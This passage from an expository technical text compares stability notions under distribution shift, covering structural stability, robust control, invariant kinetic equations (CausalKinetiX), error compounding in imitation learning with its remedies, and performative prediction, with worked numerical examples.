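Now suppose $a = 1.1$ in every environment. Even without noise, a deviation of 1 grows to 117 after 50 steps, so the system is dynamically unstable. The relationship is still shift-stable, because the distribution of $x_{t+1}$ given $x_t$ is the same in every environment and at every time step, and the prediction $1.1x_t$ always has an error variance of $\sigma^2$.

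This second result depends on knowing the relationship exactly. If a developer estimates $a$ as 1.09 instead of 1.1, the error variance increases by $0.0001$ times the average of $x_t^2$. For a system that starts at 0, this adds $6.6\sigma^2$ by step 50. When the true value is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.89, the same mistake never adds more than about $0.0005\sigma^2$. The diverging system produces its own covariate shift, because its states keep moving further from those the developer used to fit the model.

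### The closest relatives

Structural stability and robust control resemble shift stability most, because both allow the system itself to vary. Structural stability allows small changes to every part of the equations at once, so the changes it allows resemble those in a divergence ball more than an arbitrary change to one mechanism.

But it preserves only the pattern of trajectories, and prediction depends on the numerical values. Without noise, the systems with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$ are equivalent in this theory, because the relabelling $h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^{0.152}$ turns one into the other ($0.5^{0.152} = 0.9$). Yet the predictor from one has an 84% larger error in the other. Conversely, a predictor can work well in a system with a different pattern. With $a = 0.99$ the system returns to 0, and with $a = 1.01$ it escapes. If the escaping system starts from 0, predicting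 $0.99x_t$ gives an error variance only 3% too high at step 50.

In robust control, an engineer designs one controller for a set of possible systems and judges it by its performance on the worst of them. This has the same form as minimising worst-case risk over a set of shifts. The field also has a distance between systems, the gap metric, which measures the extent to which one control law can stabilise two systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) traces the metric to work by Zames and El-Sakkary in 1981.

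A control engineer needs the system to settle, even if the model of it is wrong. A controller that sets $u_t = -0.7x_t$ changes the multiplier from $a$ to $a - 0.7$, so the system settles for every $a$ between $-0.3$ and 1.7. This range includes 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, although no single predictor is right for all three. Feedback can make up for a wrong model because the controller measures the state again at every step, whereas a model that predicts a patient's diagnosis once gets no such correction.

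### Equations that hold across experiments

The relationship that should stay the same can itself be an equation for how something changes over time. Biologists, for example, describe how fast the amount of one substance in a cell changes, given the amounts of others. If an experiment feeds the cell differently, those other amounts follow new trajectories, but the same equation may still hold.

Pfister, Bauer and Peters (2019), in *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems*, developed a method called CausalKinetiX to find such equations. It assumes that there is a set of variables $S^*$ and a function $f$ such that

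$$\frac{d}{dt}Y_t^{(i)} = f\big(X_t^{S^*,(i)}\big)$$

in every repetition $i$ of every experiment. Everything else may change in any way. This carries the idea of invariant causal prediction over to differential equations, and "stable" in the paper's title has nothing to do with whether the system settles.

To score a candidate equation $M$, the method fits two curves to the measurements of $Y$ in each repetition. Curve A is a smooth curve through the data that ignores the equation. Curve B is also smooth, but its slopes have to match those that the equation predicts, with coefficients estimated only from the other experiments. If the equation has the wrong variables, or its coefficients differ between experiments, curve B fits badly. The non-invariance score is the average relative increase in squared error:

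$$T(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{RSS}_B^{(i)} - \text{RSS}_A^{(i)}}{\text{RSS}_A^{(i)}},$$

where RSS is the mean squared distance between the curve and the measurements. If curve A has an error of 0.02 in some repetition and curve B has 0.03, that repetition contributes 0.5. A low score requires an equation both to predict well and to hold across experiments.

Invariant causal prediction may return too few variables to predict well, so CausalKinetiX instead ranks whole equations, then ranks variables by how often they appear in the best equations. Pfister and colleagues tested this variable ranking in 500 simulations of a known chemical reaction, and in more than half of them it placed all the true causes above every other variable.

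Their real data were measurements of one target and 411 metabolites in a metabolic network, taken at 11 times under five experimental conditions with three repetitions each. They compared CausalKinetiX with a standard approach that picks the equation with the smallest error on the pooled data, using either 10 or 3 terms. For the second column of errors below, they held out one experiment at a time and estimated the coefficients from the other four.

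| Method | Error on the experiments used for fitting | Error on held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CausalKinetiX | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Standard approach, 10 terms | 0.83 | 2.95 |
| Standard approach, 3 terms | – | 3.45 |

The 10-term equation fits the familiar experiments better and has about twice the error on new ones. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, because the 3-term equation does even worse. However, Pfister and colleagues chose the form of each equation using all five experiments and re-estimated only its coefficients without the held-out one. Every method had this advantage, but it helps most a method that selects equations for holding in all five. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about a truly new experiment than the table suggests. (Their supplement adds a comparison that leaves one condition out of the selection too.)

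### When a controller causes its own shift

In imitation learning, an algorithm learns to control a robot or vehicle from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the current state. When this model controls the robot or vehicle, its small mistakes lead to states that the expert never visited, where its predictions may be worse. The model therefore causes a covariate shift, because the states change while the expert's action in each state stays the same.

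Suppose a system follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$ and the expert applies $u_t = -0.6x_t$, which reduces the multiplier to 0.5. If every recording starts at $x = 0$, the expert never has to act, so a learned controller that always does nothing has a training error of zero. But if a disturbance moves the state by 0.01, the deviation grows to 1.17 after 50 steps under the learned controller, whereas the expert would have halved it at each step.

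Incremental stability limits this kind of damage. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, treat the difference between the learned action and the expert's as a disturbance $\Delta_t$ to a system that the expert controls. If that system is incrementally input-to-state stable, then

$$\|x_t^{\text{learned}} - x_t^{\text{expert}}\| \le \gamma\Big(\max_{k<t} \|\Delta_k\|\Big).$$

In the example, if the action is never off by more than 0.1, the state stays within $0.1/(1-0.5) = 0.2$ of the expert's trajectory. But $\Delta_k$ is the error in states that the learned controller visits, while training measures the error in states that the expert visited. The do-nothing controller's error at $x$ is $0.6x$, which is zero at 0 and grows with the deviation.

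Pfrommer and colleagues therefore train the controller to match the expert's derivatives as well as its actions. At $x = 0$ the expert's action is 0 and its slope is $-0.6$, and a controller that matches both can recover from small deviations. The more stable the expert, the fewer derivatives the controller has to match, and with a sufficiently robust expert, ordinary behaviour cloning is enough. A developer who can't compute the expert's derivatives can approximate them by comparing the expert's actions in neighbouring states.

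Another bound starts from the stability of the learned controller instead of the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of incremental stability, in which the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially:

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

If the system has this property under the learned controller, the extra cost of using that controller is at most

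$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L) \times \text{training error},$$

where the training error adds up the differences in action along the expert's trajectories, and $L$ limits how sharply the controller's action can change with the state. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $L = 0.6$, the factor is 5.2, however long the task lasts.

But a developer who doesn't know the system's equations can't generally make sure that the learned controller is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can be disastrous even when the system is exponentially stable both without control and under the expert. They construct a family of problems where a suitable algorithm can learn the expert's actions with a training error of order $\epsilon_n$ from $n$ recordings. For any algorithm that produces a smooth controller without memory, whose randomness (if any) doesn't depend on the state, some problem in the family has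 an expected extra cost over $H$ steps of at least

$$C_2 \min\Big\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

Here $C_2$ is a constant and $M$ limits the controller's curvature. Over 100 steps, the first term grows 131-fold.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. In one version, a deviation in a certain direction is multiplied at each step by $1.5 + k$ in system 1 and by $-0.875 + k$ in system 2, where $k$ is the controller's response to that deviation. The expert for system 1 uses $k = -1.5$ and the expert for system 2 uses $k = 0.875$, so each removes the deviation at once. The recordings never contain this deviation, so nobody can tell from them which $k$ is right. No single $k$ works for both systems, because the multipliers always differ by 2.375 and both must lie between $-1$ and 1 for the deviation to shrink. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems,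 but it would fail to imitate the experts in the rest of the recordings.

In their simulations of this type of system, the controller's error when deployed rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better in the long run than ordinary behaviour cloning. A low validation error on the expert's states is therefore no evidence that the controller is safe to use.

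If the system may be unstable without control, the lower bound grows as $2^H$ up to a constant limit. This holds for every learning algorithm and every type of controller, as long as the system has enough state variables for the length of the task. The same paper also shows that behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's recordings cover the surrounding states well enough. The error bound then grows only in proportion to $H$.

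Two techniques that roboticists already used, action chunking and exploratory data collection, address these cases. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for each in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

With action chunking, the controller chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. If the system is incrementally stable without control, the effect of a mistake shrinks before the controller next responds to the state. For long enough chunks, the total squared error in use is at most a constant times the training error, regardless of the length of the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry out each one in full. Predicting several actions and then choosing again after the first does not give this protection. The method also depends on the system's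 own stability, which robots often get from a low-level controller that tracks a commanded position.

For systems without that stability, the developer can change the data by adding noise to the actions the machine carries out while the expert demonstrates the task. The developer still records the action the expert intended. In the earlier example, the noise would push the state away from 0, and the recordings would contain the expert's response of $-0.6x$. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing these recordings with undisturbed ones, because noisy recordings alone can leave an error that depends on the size of the noise, however much data the developer collects. The theory also assumes that the expert stabilises the system and that the equations are smooth.

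Neither remedy deals with a system that differs from the one in the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) separates shift caused by policy errors from shift caused by disturbances and wrong models of the system. It uses TaSIL against policy errors and adds a low-level adaptive controller to compensate for the rest. This controller is guaranteed to keep the distribution of the system's state within a set of distributions bounded in Wasserstein distance. Worst-case risk uses similar sets, but there the statistician assumes that the new distribution will lie in the set, whereas here the controller acts to keep it there.

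### When a model changes the data it learns from

Predictions can also change the outcomes they are about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces:

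$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Retraining such a model on new data returns the same model.

For example, suppose publishing a forecast $\theta$ changes the mean outcome to $1 + 0.5\theta$. A forecaster who minimises squared error on the latest data will forecast their mean, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1 + 0.5\theta$. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. When the forecast is 2, the mean outcome is also 2, so retraining changes nothing.

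Retraining is therefore a dynamical system, with the model as its state. Each round halves the distance from 2, so 2 is an asymptotically stable equilibrium in the sense of control theory. If outcomes responded more strongly, with a mean of $1 + 1.1\theta$, the forecasts would start at 1, 2.1, 3.31 and grow without limit. A performatively stable forecast would still exist, at $-10$, but retraining would move the forecasts away from it.

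Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for convergence, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states as $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient can change. For the forecasts above, $\gamma/\beta = 1$, so the condition holds when $\epsilon$ is 0.5 but not when it is 1.1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for other ways of updating a model, covering any online algorithm whose average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory to decisions that determine whose outcomes become known, as when a bank learns about repayment only from people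 who got a loan.

A developer can check for performative stability by deploying the model, collecting new data, and testing whether a model fitted to those data does any better on them. A model can pass this check without being the best one available. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because developers can't tell from the data a stable model produces whether another model would do better on the data its own deployment would produce.

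Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature $X$ is $1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the optimal model, which has the lowest error on the data that results from its use, has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the values of $\theta$ are 0.25 and 0.33, and the mean squared errors are 0.188 and 0.183. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the extremeness adds. When the loss is well behaved and outcomes respond only weakly to the model, stable and optimal models are provably close together.

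Performative stability also requires that the map $\mathcal{D}$ stay the same. If the mean outcome is $1 + 0.5\theta$ in one town and $1 + 0.8\theta$ in another, the stable forecasts are 2 and 5. Publishing the first town's forecast of 2 in the second town would produce a mean outcome of 2.6. Retraining there would eventually reach 5, but the first forecast would be wrong, and the forecaster could not have known this from any amount of data from the first town.
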